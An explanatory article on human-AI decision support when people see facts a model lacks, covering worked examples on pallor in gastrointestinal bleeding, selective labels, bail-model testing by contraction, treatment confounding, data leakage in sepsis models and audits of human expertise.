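# Human-AI decision support when the human has information the model lacks

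## What the human sees that the model does not

In human-AI decision support, a model computes an estimate about a case and a person decides what to do. Doctors use such estimates to decide whether to admit or discharge patients, child-protection workers to choose which reports to investigate, and judges to set bail. The person and the model seldom have the same information. The model receives the data its builders connected it to, usually coded fields from a database, while the person has met the patient or taken the call. Psychologists were already arguing about what to make of this difference in the 1950s, when the models were short formulas.

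When a patient comes to an emergency room with bleeding in the stomach or bowel, the physician has to decide whether the bleeding is severe enough for a hospital bed. One aid is the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a risk score that combines nine recorded items, such as whether the patient has liver disease. The physician can read those nine items too, but she can also look at the patient and see, for example, that the patient is pale. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) study this decision in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. They start from the fact that two patients with the same recorded items must get the same score, however different they look.

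The model inputs, X, are the features that the deployed model receives for a case. The outcome, Y, is 1 here if the patient has an adverse event and 0 if not. The score is the model's estimated probability that Y is 1 (or its estimate of Y, where Y is a quantity such as a house price), and it depends only on X. A score is calibrated if it matches the outcome rate among all the cases that get it, so that one in five of the patients scored 20% has the event. Private features, U, are facts about the case that the human observes and the deployed model does not receive, such as pallor. X and U together form the joint feature set, which is everything the human and model could use by pooling their information.

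Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, draw nearly the same distinction and give everyday examples. A monitoring system can process hours of bedside measurements that no physician would read, but the physician notices a change in the patient's mood. A child-protection model receives administrative records about a family, while the hotline worker hears the caller. Teachers check automated recommendations about their students against the students' body language and what the students tell them.

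Which information a model lacks depends on how it is deployed. Holstein and colleagues mention a predictor of recovery after cardiac arrest that takes only EEG signals (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). The physician may also have a series of structured test results for the same patient, which are as unavailable to that predictor as the look on the patient's face. Once an engineer connects the test results, they move from U to X. With models that accept notes, images and speech, much more information can move into X, including pallor if somebody photographs the patient or types the word "pale". What the human can see also varies. For example, a specialist who advises by telephone cannot see the patient's colour either. People who use these systems often do not know which information the model has. Hotline workers told interviewers that they were unsure about this and wanted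 the interface to make it clearer.

### What does not count as a private feature

A physician who admits a patient despite a low score may have noticed something the model's inputs leave out, or she may have read the same inputs better. According to Alur and colleagues, an expert who adds something to a model may have information outside its inputs, apply to those inputs a rule outside the class of models under consideration, or do both. A better model trained on the same fields can learn a better reading of them, but it can't recover pallor from fields that carry no information about it. Pallor is partly a sign of low haemoglobin, which the laboratory measures anyway, so its value as a private feature is only what it adds to the recorded values.

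A physician may also know what the patient wants. That preference changes the loss attached to each decision but not the estimate of Y. If two patients have the same 20% risk but only one would accept a fair amount of danger to sleep at home, the right decision differs between them. A physician who sends that patient home has not disagreed with the score, though the hospital's log may record an override, meaning a human decision that departs from the model's recommendation.

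Physicians' decisions also reflect error. A physician who saw a terrible bleed yesterday may admit too many patients today. One who finds a patient tiresome, or is prejudiced against people like him, may take his complaint less seriously. The model does not receive the physician's irritation either, but the irritation carries no information about Y. No one can tell from a log of decisions whether a physician responded to pallor, a sharper reading of the chart, a patient's wish or a bad mood, because each leaves the same entry.

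### How much pallor is worth

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical recorded values, so the model gives them all a score of 20%. A physician looks at each of them.

| | Patients | Adverse events | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 250 | 125 | 50% |
| Not pale | 750 | 75 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The 20% score is calibrated, so an audit comparing scores with outcomes would show no error. But for someone who can see the patients, the right probability is 50% for those who are pale and 10% for the rest.

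We can measure the difference with mean squared error, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. If every patient gets 20%, the 200 patients with an event each have a squared error of 0.64 and the other 800 each have 0.04, so the average is 0.16. If pale patients get 50% and the others 10%, the average is 0.25 for the pale patients and 0.09 for the others, or 0.13 when weighted by group size. The reduction of 0.03 is exactly the variance between the two groups, since a quarter of the patients are 30 points above 20% and three quarters are 10 points below it, and 0.25 × 0.3² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.03.

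The arithmetic generalises. Write s(X) for the score, E for an average over cases and Var for a variance. Then

E[(Y − s(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X, U)] + E[Var(E[Y | X, U] | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − s(X))²]

The left side is the score's error. On the right, E[Var(Y | X, U)] is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has both X and U and uses them perfectly, which is 0.13 in the example. The middle term measures how much the correct probability varies among cases with the same X once the private features U are included, which is 0.03 here. The last term is the error from the model's imperfect use of X. It is zero in the example because 20% is the correct probability given X alone. A better model built on the same inputs can reduce the last term to zero but cannot change the middle one.

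A smaller squared error does not always change a decision. If the hospital admits patients whose risk is 30% or more, a physician who uses only the score sends all 1,000 home, while one who also uses pallor admits 250, including 125 of the 200 who will have an event. If the hospital admits at 5% or more, which may be sensible for a dangerous condition, both physicians admit all 1,000, so pallor does not affect the decision even though it predicts the outcome as well as before.

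### The value of a second source

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build this dependence on the decision into their definitions. The value of a source S, written v(S), is the lowest expected loss that a decision-maker can reach without any information about the case, minus the lowest that she can reach with S. The marginal value of information is how much a source can lower the expected loss of someone who already has another source and uses both perfectly. For an AI signal A and a human who already has information H, it is

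v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

Under squared error, the marginal value of a signal is the reduction in variance it brings, such as the 0.03 above for pallor when the person already has the score. Under logarithmic loss, it is the mutual information between the signal and the outcome, given what the person already has. The relevant quantity is v(A | H) for a hospital considering buying a model for its physicians, and v(H | A) for one considering taking the physician out of the decision.

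A source's value on its own is a poor guide to its marginal value, which is what it adds to the information a person already has. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of marginal value to standalone value can be any number from zero upwards. It is close to zero when a model summarises an X-ray that an expert has already read. The model may be excellent and would help a novice, but the expert gains almost nothing from it. A buyer can therefore learn little from a high benchmark score about how much the model will help a particular user.

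Their example at the other extreme is a rare disease that one patient in 1,000 has. The physician and the model each flag 70% of the patients who have the disease and 1% of those who do not. In a million patients, 1,000 are ill and 999,000 are not, so each source flags 700 of the ill and 9,990 of the healthy. A patient with one flag has a 6.5% chance of being ill, and few doctors would start a burdensome treatment on that basis. If the two sources make their mistakes independently, both flag 490 of the ill and only about 100 of the healthy, so a patient with two flags has an 83.1% chance of being ill. Each flag multiplies the odds of illness by 70, so odds that start at 1 to 999 are still well below even after one flag but reach nearly 5 to 1 after two.

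Suppose that a missed case and a needless treatment are equally bad, so that treatment makes sense when the patient's chance of having the disease is above 50%. Without any flags, the best policy is to treat nobody, which misses 1,000 cases in a million patients. That is still the best policy with flags from only the physician or only the model, so the value of either source alone is zero. Together, the two sources justify treating the 590 patients who have both flags. The hospital then misses 510 cases and treats 100 people needlessly, making 610 mistakes instead of 1,000. The figure of 83.1% depends on the sources being independent, and it falls as more of the model's evidence is evidence that the human already has.

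Most people hope for complementarity, which means that the human and the model make better decisions together than either does alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define this as the team having a lower loss than either one on a set of past cases. They point out that nobody can check this condition until the outcomes are known, so it can't guide a physician's decision about a current patient. They add that a weak human and a weak model can meet it by doing slightly better together, and that it treats a tiny gain like a large one and ignores the time needed to achieve it.

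Private features make complementarity possible but do not guarantee it, because their marginal value assumes that the human uses them perfectly. For squared error and a family of related losses, Amin and colleagues show that the real gain from adding an AI signal to a human's information is the signal's marginal value minus a penalty, which grows with the distance between the human's decision and the best decision given both sources. The same identity holds when a human adds private features to a calibrated score. In the example of the 1,000 patients, a physician might correctly put those with normal colour at 10% but put the pale ones at 90%. She has moved every estimate in the right direction, but her penalty is 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.04, which exceeds pallor's marginal value of 0.03. Her mean squared error is therefore 0.17, compared with 0.16 for a colleague who used only the score.

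### The broken leg and the record since 1954

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the University of Minnesota psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic case for overriding a formula. A formula gives a high probability that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. Anybody would override the formula. The case is persuasive because a broken leg is unmistakable, is almost certain to affect an evening out, and is so rare that someone building the formula would hardly have enough examples to include it. Pallor has none of these advantages. Physicians may disagree about who is pale, and half of the pale patients in the example do not have the event.

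The same book reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians with formulas, and in none of them did the clinicians predict better. By 1986 Meehl had counted some 90 such studies, of which barely half a dozen tended to favour the clinician, and Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, put the total closer to 140. These studies are less direct evidence about private features than their number suggests. Meehl wanted to know who combines data better, and his ground rule was that both sides should have exactly the same data, so a comparison that follows the rule excludes U by design.

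Many studies broke the rule, usually by giving the clinician all the information used in the formula plus some extra. Dawes and colleagues observe that such a comparison is conclusive only when the formula predicts better, since the clinician has then failed to benefit from the extra information. When the clinician predicts better, we can't tell whether she combined the facts well or merely had more of them, and the formula might have won with the same additions.

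In Pennsylvania, a formula predicted parole outcomes better than interviewers who had more information. The interviewers met the prisoners, had their files, and rated each one's prospects. None of their ratings correlated above 0.06 with success or failure on parole over the following year. A formula using only type of offence, number of convictions, and breaches of prison rules reached 0.22, which is also weak. Among parolees who committed a new crime, the interviewers' ratings of potential for assault correlated at 0.27 with the seriousness of the crime, while a yes-or-no record of past heroin use correlated at 0.45. Researchers could follow up only the prisoners who were released, about 85% of those considered, so the figures do not show how well the interviewers judged the ones they turned down. Still, the interviews provided plenty of information that the formula lacked, and it did very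 little for the predictions.

The exceptions come mostly from medicine, and they are inconclusive. In one study, a critical-care specialist who had examined the patients predicted outcomes better than APACHE-II, a severity score for intensive care. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the examination may have supplied valid predictors that the score lacked but could have included. They note that a later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival to discharge better than clinical judgment of this kind.

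In a parallel case from dentistry, López‐Galindo, Troiano and colleagues (2026, *Can Artificial Intelligence Match Human Expertise in Long‐Term Periodontal Prognosis?*) asked 12 gum specialists and 11 general dentists whether each of some 300 teeth would last ten years. The dentists had radiographs and full charts, while the model had coded variables from the same records. The researchers measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen tooth that was later lost gets a worse prognosis than one that survived (0.5 is chance). It was 0.714 for the specialists, 0.711 for the general dentists and 0.621 for the model. The dentists may have seen something on the radiographs that the coding left out, or they may have weighed the same facts better; the study could not separate these explanations. Their advantage also depended on how the results were analysed. For teeth lost to gum disease,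 the AUCs were 0.768, 0.751 and 0.751, with no significant difference between them. With the same fixed cut-off for all groups, the dentists were more accurate than the model, at about 75% against 69%. When the researchers chose a separate cut-off for each group, the model was right about 67.5% of the teeth and neither group of dentists reached 58%.

All these studies compare human judgment with a formula. In decision support, the human sees the formula's output and may change it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl's *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) reports that people who may override a formula often do worse than the formula, because they see too many "broken legs", or reasons to treat a case as an exception. Their 1993 chapter describes two of the experiments behind this finding. In one, diagnosticians received a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis by the profile of a personality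 test, and their own judgments were less valid than the rule. In the other, participants picked the winners of a baseball award, knowing that the candidate whose team had finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew the game well did worse than people who did not, apparently because they used the rule less, and both groups did worse than the rule would have alone.

Dawes and colleagues concede that there are few such tests, and neither experiment is much like the emergency room. The diagnosticians worked from test profiles, as the rule did, without seeing a patient. The baseball experiment is closer, since some of the experts may have remembered who won, but the additional knowledge still did not help them. Having private features therefore permits an override but does not prove it right. A physician who sees that a patient is pale has good reason to raise the model's estimate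 of 20%. She can learn whether to raise it to 50% or 90% only from what happened to other pale patients with the same score.

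## Building a model from records shaped by what people saw

A hospital's records show what happened to other pale patients only after physicians had looked at them and acted. The physicians admitted some and sent others home, treated some sooner, and ordered extra tests for some. The database doesn't include pallor, but pallor influenced which outcomes the hospital could record, what those outcomes were, and which tests appear beside them. A model trained on the records learns these effects even though pallor isn't one of its inputs.

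### Outcomes that only some patients have

Take again the 1,000 patients with identical recorded values. Suppose the hospital wants to predict who would have an adverse event if sent home, and that this would happen to 125 of the 250 pale patients and 75 of the 750 others. The hospital learns the answer only for patients who do go home, since nobody knows what would have happened there to someone who spent the night on a ward. The physicians can see pallor, and they admit 200 of the pale patients and 50 of the others. These are the patients left in the training data:

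| | Sent home | Adverse events | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Not pale | 700 | 70 | 10% |
| All sent home | 750 | 95 | 12.7% |

A model trained on these 750 records gives every patient with these values a score of 12.7%. The correct figure is 20% for all 1,000 patients and 42% for the 250 the physicians admitted. An ordinary audit would miss this error because the test records also come from patients who went home, and 12.7% is correct for them.

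*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. Labels are selective when outcomes exist only for cases that past decision-makers treated in a certain way. In the notation of *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021), the builder wants P(Y = 1 | X) but gets P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), where D = 1 is the decision that lets the outcome be seen. The problem affects testing as much as training, because the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the evaluator hopes to improve (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

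Statisticians usually correct a lopsided sample by reweighting it. If physicians sent home only half of the patients with liver disease, each one who went home counts twice. This works if the recorded features explain the choice. In the example they do not, because all 1,000 patients have the same record. All 750 who went home therefore get the same weight, and the estimate stays at 12.7%. Holstein and colleagues note that such corrections assume that humans observe no relevant feature that the model lacks. A hospital that keeps a physician in the decision because she can see the patient is assuming that she does observe such features.

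Reweighting also requires positivity, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of a recorded outcome. If physicians never send home anyone with a very low haemoglobin, there are no such patients to give extra weight.

The distortion grows with the physicians' skill. If they had admitted 250 patients at random, or for reasons unrelated to the outcome, the rate among those sent home would still have been about 20%. So using private features more skillfully makes the resulting records worse training data in this respect.

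### Testing a bail model by contraction

In court cases, researchers can work around the missing outcomes, at least when testing a model. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied New York City judges who decided whether defendants would await trial at home or in jail. Under state law at the time, judges were to consider the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, and the researchers trained a model to predict that risk from the defendant's record and current charge. Judges also see how a defendant behaves in the courtroom and hear what the lawyers say.

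If the model would jail someone whom the judge released, researchers know the outcome under both decisions, because a defendant in jail can't skip a court date. If the model would release someone whom the judge jailed, they don't know how that person would have behaved. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, therefore uses only changes from release to jail.

Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss a court date. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 110 miss one. The researchers rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk score and treat the 100 with the highest scores as if they had been jailed, which leaves 800 released, the same number as the strict judge. If court records show that 45 of those 100 missed court, 90 failures remain among the 800, compared with the strict judge's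 110. The comparison is fair because random assignment makes the two groups of defendants similar, and the researchers don't have to guess any outcomes because the lenient judge actually released all 900.

The strict judge's 110 already includes any benefit she got from watching defendants in court, so private features don't invalidate the comparison. But the model's 90 depends partly on the lenient judge, who had already jailed 100 people, perhaps for reasons only she could see. Those people stay in jail throughout the exercise, so it compares a strict judge with a lenient judge followed by a model. A model working alone might release some of them, and the court has no data on what they would have done if released. The estimate is a better guide to how the model would perform alone if it would have jailed most of the same people.

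Contraction has other limits. It can test a model only at release rates below that of the most lenient judge, and it is imprecise if that judge handled few cases. It fails if lenient judges get easier defendants, so using it in a hospital would require patients to be assigned to physicians more or less at random. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that this is common, since senior physicians tend to see more severe cases and night-shift hotline workers take different calls than day-shift workers do. Contraction also doesn't correct the training data.

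Judges in New York released nearly half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56% of those released failed to appear. This finding relies only on observed outcomes. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk rather than just the next-riskiest, which is why the model could do better at the same release rate. The study's best-known figures are less secure. In a simulation, ranking defendants by score cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% at the judges' own jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more failures. The simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed, so their outcomes have to be estimated from released defendants with similar records. Private features make those estimates doubtful, and Kleinberg and colleagues checked how the gains held up if the jailed defendants were riskier than their records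 suggested.

Later work on the same city supports a narrower claim. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Judges may also have aims that a count of missed court dates doesn't measure, such as preventing violent crime or keeping parents out of jail.

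### Treatments that make risky patients look safe

Outcomes can mislead a model even if the hospital records all of them. *Intelligible Models for Healthcare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that predicted death from pneumonia so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One of the systems learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying. The rule fit the data because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have deprived them of the care that kept them alive. The project's neural network predicted more accurately than logistic regression, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because they could not see what other patterns like this it had learned.

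A doctor reading the rules could spot the absurd one about asthma because asthma was a recorded feature. Pallor isn't recorded, so no rule would reveal that physicians were responding to it. Suppose that physicians treat all 250 pale patients immediately, and that the treatment cuts their risk from 50% to 8%. The records then show 20 adverse events among the pale patients and 75 among the others, or 9.5% overall. That 9.5% is a perfectly calibrated forecast of risk under present care. But if the hospital starts sending everyone with a predicted risk below 10% home without treatment, 200 of the 1,000 patients will have an event.

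Adding the treatment to the model's inputs doesn't solve the problem. The model would estimate a rate of 8% among treated patients and 10% among untreated ones, as if treatment lowered the rate by only two percentage points, when it lowered it by 42 points for the patients who got it.

The same thing happens in child protection. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a social worker's visit may reduce the danger to a child, and then a call that rightly caused alarm is recorded as one that no harm followed. The records can also overstate risk. A physician who expects a patient to die may withdraw treatment, and the death then counts as evidence that similar patients die.

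Nobody can recover pallor from the old files, but an analyst can work out how strongly it would have to have driven the treatment to overturn a conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, use a version with a single number, Γ (capital gamma). Let e(X) be the probability of treatment for patients with record X, which an analyst can estimate from the data. Let e(X, U) be the probability for patients who also have the private features U, which she can't. The assumption is

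1/Γ ≤ [e(X, U) / (1 − e(X, U))] ÷ [e(X) / (1 − e(X))] ≤ Γ

Private features can multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most Γ. If Γ is 1, physicians used nothing outside the record. If Γ is 4 and half the patients with some record get the treatment, the true probability for any one of them can be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

Gao and Yin give a toy case, which is easier to follow with their signs reversed so that higher numbers are better. All patients have the same record, and half of them have a private feature. For patients with the feature, treatment gains 2 points and no treatment gains nothing. For patients without it, treatment gains nothing and no treatment gains 1 point. The physicians treat 80% of the patients who have the feature and 20% of those who do not, which earns 1.2 points per patient. (Gao and Yin write this 30-point shift from an even chance as a small γ of 0.3,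 which corresponds to Γ = 4.)

Treating everyone would produce an average gain of only 1 point per patient. But the treated patients in the records gained 1.6 points on average, because 80% of them had the private feature. An analyst who assumes that all patients would gain as much would replace the physicians with a rule to treat everyone, which would make things worse.

If she allows for Γ = 4, she has to consider that the patients who did well may have been especially likely to get the treatment. In the worst case, each treated patient who gained 2 points had an 80% chance of treatment and so represents 1.25 patients, while each who gained nothing had a 20% chance and represents 5. Among 100 treated patients, the 80 who gained 2 points then represent 100 patients, and the 20 who gained nothing represent another 100, so the average gain falls from 1.6 points to 1. This is below the physicians'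 1.2, so the physicians keep the decision.

The worst case for treating everyone drops below 1.2 once Γ passes a break-even point of about 2.7. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know Γ exactly, only to judge whether something physicians saw could have multiplied the odds of treatment by more than 2.7. To gauge this, she can remove a strong recorded feature, such as haemoglobin, from the model of who gets treated and see how much the odds change. If removing haemoglobin changes them by a factor of only 1.5, a factor of 2.7 from pallor would be surprising.

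Gao and Yin build the bound into a method for learning which cases to leave to humans, and they test what happens when Γ is set wrong. In a synthetic test, assuming too small a Γ gave no improvement over the baseline of never treating. On loan and stroke data, assuming too large a Γ reduced performance somewhat, but the method still beat the baseline. The loan and stroke records were real, but Gao and Yin simulated the decision-makers and made their hidden information obey the bound. The experiments therefore support erring on the high side when setting Γ, but they don't measure how large Γ is among real physicians or loan officers.

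### Suspicion that leaks into the inputs

Physicians also leave traces of what they saw. A physician who is worried by how a patient looks orders a blood culture, and the database records the order. If the builder includes that field in X, the score the physician sees partly reflects her own suspicion. This is a form of leakage, because the inputs contain a product of the judgment that the model is supposed to support.

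*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that a model should get as much data as possible, because informative data improve its predictions and the algorithm will discard the rest. A physician's order for a culture is informative in this way. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same vital signs and 58 of them are developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Physicians suspect sepsis in 100 of the patients and order cultures for them. Of these 100, 40 have sepsis, compared with 18 of the other 900. Without the orders as an input, the model gives every patient a 5.8% risk and its AUC is 0.5. With them, it gives 40% to the patients who had cultures ordered and 2% to the rest, and its AUC rises to 0.81. But a physician who ordered a culture learns nothing from the 40%, because the score rose only in response to her own suspicion. If she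 treats it as a second opinion, she counts that suspicion twice.

What clinicians see shapes much of what real medical records contain. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, examined 272 common laboratory tests in the records of about 670,000 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether the test had been ordered was associated with whether the patient survived, regardless of the result. Of the 174 tests for which the result and the timing of the order could be compared, timing was the better predictor of three-year survival for 118. Timing can be informative because a blood test ordered at three in the morning usually means that someone was worried about the patient.

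Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well models could predict patient outcomes from such traces alone. They used 42.9 million hospital admissions and gave their models demographic details, information available at admission, and the charges from the first day, which list what clinicians ordered but not the test results. The models reached an AUC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. These figures are close to published results for models that had the full medical record. An AUC of 0.89 for hospital deaths is therefore no evidence that a model has found something the clinicians did not know. The full-record models may still use physiology, since two sets of inputs can predict equally well for different reasons.

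The most direct test discards every score computed after clinicians became suspicious. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, did this for a sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of medical-record software. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, with sepsis in 4.9% of them. The AUC was 0.62 when they included all scores computed before a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. But clinicians often act before then, so the researchers also discarded every score computed after the first sign of a treatment plan, such as antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. The AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The score did not separate the patients who would develop sepsis from the rest during the hours when a warning could have told the staff something new.

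Leakage is harmful when the score goes back to the person whose suspicion produced it, but it can be useful when the score alerts someone else. An early-warning system called CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) uses leakage in this second way. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient check vital signs more often than scheduled, add comments to the chart and withhold certain medicines, often before the vital signs look alarming. CONCERN turns these patterns into a risk level that the whole care team can see.

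Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, tested CONCERN for a year in two American health systems. They randomised 74 hospital units, half to CONCERN and half to usual care, and the trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. In the CONCERN units, patients' risk of death at any given point in the stay was 35.6% lower (hazard ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78). Stays were about a tenth shorter, and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more frequent, which is consistent with teams acting sooner on patients who were getting worse.

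This is much stronger evidence than an AUC because it concerns what happened to patients. However, it does not show how much the nurses' charting contributed, since no group of units received a similar display based on vital signs alone. The signal also depends on nurses continuing to chart as they did before, so a hospital that automates the measurements or standardises the comments may erase it. A more direct way to get the same kind of information is to ask people for their intended decision and give that to the model as an input.

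### Using experts' decisions as labels

De-Arteaga and colleagues find a different use for past decisions in their study of a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls to investigate. The county's model predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home. Placement is a serious and fairly clear-cut outcome, but it covers only part of what workers look for, since many children at risk need help that doesn't involve removing them. The data also include investigation outcomes only for calls that workers chose to investigate.

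The method starts with a second model, which predicts the workers' decision from the recorded features. The researchers look for cases in which it gives one decision a probability of at least 95%. Only one worker assesses each call, so they can't measure agreement between workers directly and use high predictability instead. This can be misleading if, for example, one person takes all the calls on Sunday nights, because the model may have learned that person's habits. The researchers therefore calculate how each prediction would change if a given worker's cases had slightly more weight, and discard predictions that depend heavily on one worker or a few. The remaining cases take the workers' decision as their training label, and all others keep their observed outcome.

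This procedure avoids cases where the decision depends on private features. Suppose that, for a certain kind of family, the decision depends on what the caller says. Families with the same record will then get different decisions, so the predicted probability will be something like 60%, well below 95%. A rare private feature can still leave the probability high. If one call in 50 contains something alarming, the model can predict with 98% confidence that workers will screen out that kind of family. But the procedure also requires a case's actual decision to match the prediction, so the one alarming call keeps its observed outcome.

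The workers' decisions can thus help where reweighting cannot. When experts always make the decision that hides the outcome, there are no outcomes to reweight, but a model can learn from the experts' consistent judgment. The method does not correct the distortion in the remaining cases, and De-Arteaga and colleagues say that it neither eases nor worsens the problem of private features.

They tested the combined labels on 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county had a model. A model trained only on placement was poor at giving high ranks to calls in which investigators later confirmed the allegations or offered the family services. A model trained only on workers' decisions did well on those calls but much worse on placement. The combined labels improved precision on confirmed allegations and services without reducing performance on placement. All these comparisons use calls that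 workers had chosen to investigate, so selective labels limit the evaluation too.

The method assumes that experts who agree are right. In simulations with emergency-room data, the combined labels raised the AUC from 0.796 to about 0.86 when the experts were right about the patients they agreed on. When the researchers made every simulated expert turn away all women, the AUC fell from 0.795 to 0.602, because the model learned the prejudice as though it were expertise. Biases that only half the experts held, or that left some decisions uncertain, did not have this effect. A builder can't tell from the data alone whether agreement comes from knowledge or from a shared mistake, so someone who knows the field has to judge.

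### Checks for the builder

The sepsis study suggests a check that any builder with time-stamped records can run. For each case, the builder finds the earliest human action that shows suspicion, computes the score from data available before it, and reports the accuracy at that moment beside the usual figure. Cases in which nobody acted also need a cut-off, such as a similar number of hours after arrival. Otherwise the model gets a short stretch of data for one group and a whole stay for the other. The relevant time for each input is when it became available in the system, since a laboratory may enter a result hours after a nurse drew the blood.

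A builder should also remove inputs that the decision itself creates, such as orders, referrals, transfers and billing codes. Deleting the column of orders is not enough, because a lactate value exists only if someone asked for it, and a model can learn from the presence of the value even if it never sees the order. A builder can see how much of a model's accuracy these traces could account for by training a separate model on them alone, as Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues did. If the model is meant to pass one person's concern on to another, as CONCERN is, the builder may want to keep the traces, but then has to tell users whose concern the score reflects.

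Neither check finds a private feature that is not reflected in the inputs. To find one, the builder has to ask the decision-makers which facts they use and compare their answers with the model's inputs field by field. The comparison would also give users such as the hotline workers the information they asked for. For each fact the model lacks, the builder can ask whether it influenced who was released, treated or tested, and so which of the distortions to expect. If physicians keep naming pallor and no field contains it, the hospital can have them record it for a sample of patients before they see the score.

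## Testing whether the human's extra information predicts the outcome

Few hospitals have a data field for pallor, but every hospital records whether the physician admitted the patient. If physicians see something that matters and act on it, adding their decisions to the model's inputs should improve predictions of the outcome. Let Ŷ be the physician's decision, with 1 for admitting the patient and 0 for sending her home. The hypothesis to test is that, among patients with the same model inputs X, Ŷ is unrelated to the outcome Y. If the data contradict this hypothesis, the decisions contain information about the outcome that no model could extract from X.

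### Patients with identical records

The most direct test is to compare patients with identical inputs and see whether those the physicians admitted had more adverse events than those they sent home. Alur and colleagues tried this on 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding who came to three hospitals in one American health system between 2014 and 2018. They defined an adverse event as needing an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or going home and having to be readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of the patients had one. The inputs were the nine items of the Glasgow-Blatchford Score. Because the score uses coarse scales (a six-point scale for haemoglobin, for example), patients with identical inputs are fairly easy to find.

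The researchers set aside a fifth of the patients for later checks and sorted the other 2,893 by their nine inputs into 669 groups, averaging just over four patients each. Decisions seemed to track outcomes within some groups, but the groups are too small to show which ones. If a physician admits two of four patients with identical inputs, and those two have the adverse events, her decisions were all correct, but chance would produce the same result one time in six. Running 669 tests at the usual 5% level can yield about 33 false positives. The standard correction accepts a group only if chance would produce its result less than once in 13,000 tries. Even a physician who made no mistakes could not meet that standard in a group of fewer than 17 patients.

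Grouping patients by their Glasgow-Blatchford score gives much larger groups, since the score has only 24 possible values. Physicians' decisions still predicted adverse events at most of these values, including those just above and below 2, where doctors consider sending patients home. But this shows only that the physicians know something the formula doesn't use. A better model might distinguish between patients with the same score using the same nine items as the formula.

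### Swapping decisions between matched patients

We can pool the evidence from small groups if we ask only whether physicians use anything outside X, not for which patients they use it. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) do this by pairing patients with the same nine inputs. Suppose the physician admitted one patient in a pair and sent the other home, and one of the two later had an adverse event. If she used nothing beyond X that bears on the outcome, she was as likely to admit the patient who didn't have the event as the one who did, so swapping her two decisions would give a record just as probable as the real one.

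The tester first forms as many pairs of patients with identical inputs as possible, using each patient once. In each of 1,000 copies of the data, she flips a coin for every pair and swaps the two decisions if it lands heads. She then counts the errors in each copy, which are patients admitted without an event or sent home with one. The p-value is the share of copies with as few errors as the real data. If it is very small, the physicians were using information that the inputs lack.

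A swap changes the number of errors only if the two patients had different decisions and different outcomes. Alur and colleagues found 44 such pairs among 1,000 pairs of identical patients. The physicians admitted the right patient in 42 of them and the wrong one in 2. Chance alone would produce a result at least this good about once in 18 billion tries, but with 1,000 copies the test can only show that the p-value is below 0.001. With just 100 pairs, the physicians were right in 5 informative pairs and wrong in 1, and the p-value was 0.061, so the test needs many patients to find a few informative pairs.

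The result doesn't depend on how much worse a missed bleed is than a needless night in hospital. Every swap that changes the number of errors either adds one of each kind or removes one of each, so any fixed positive weights for the two errors rank the copies in the same order.

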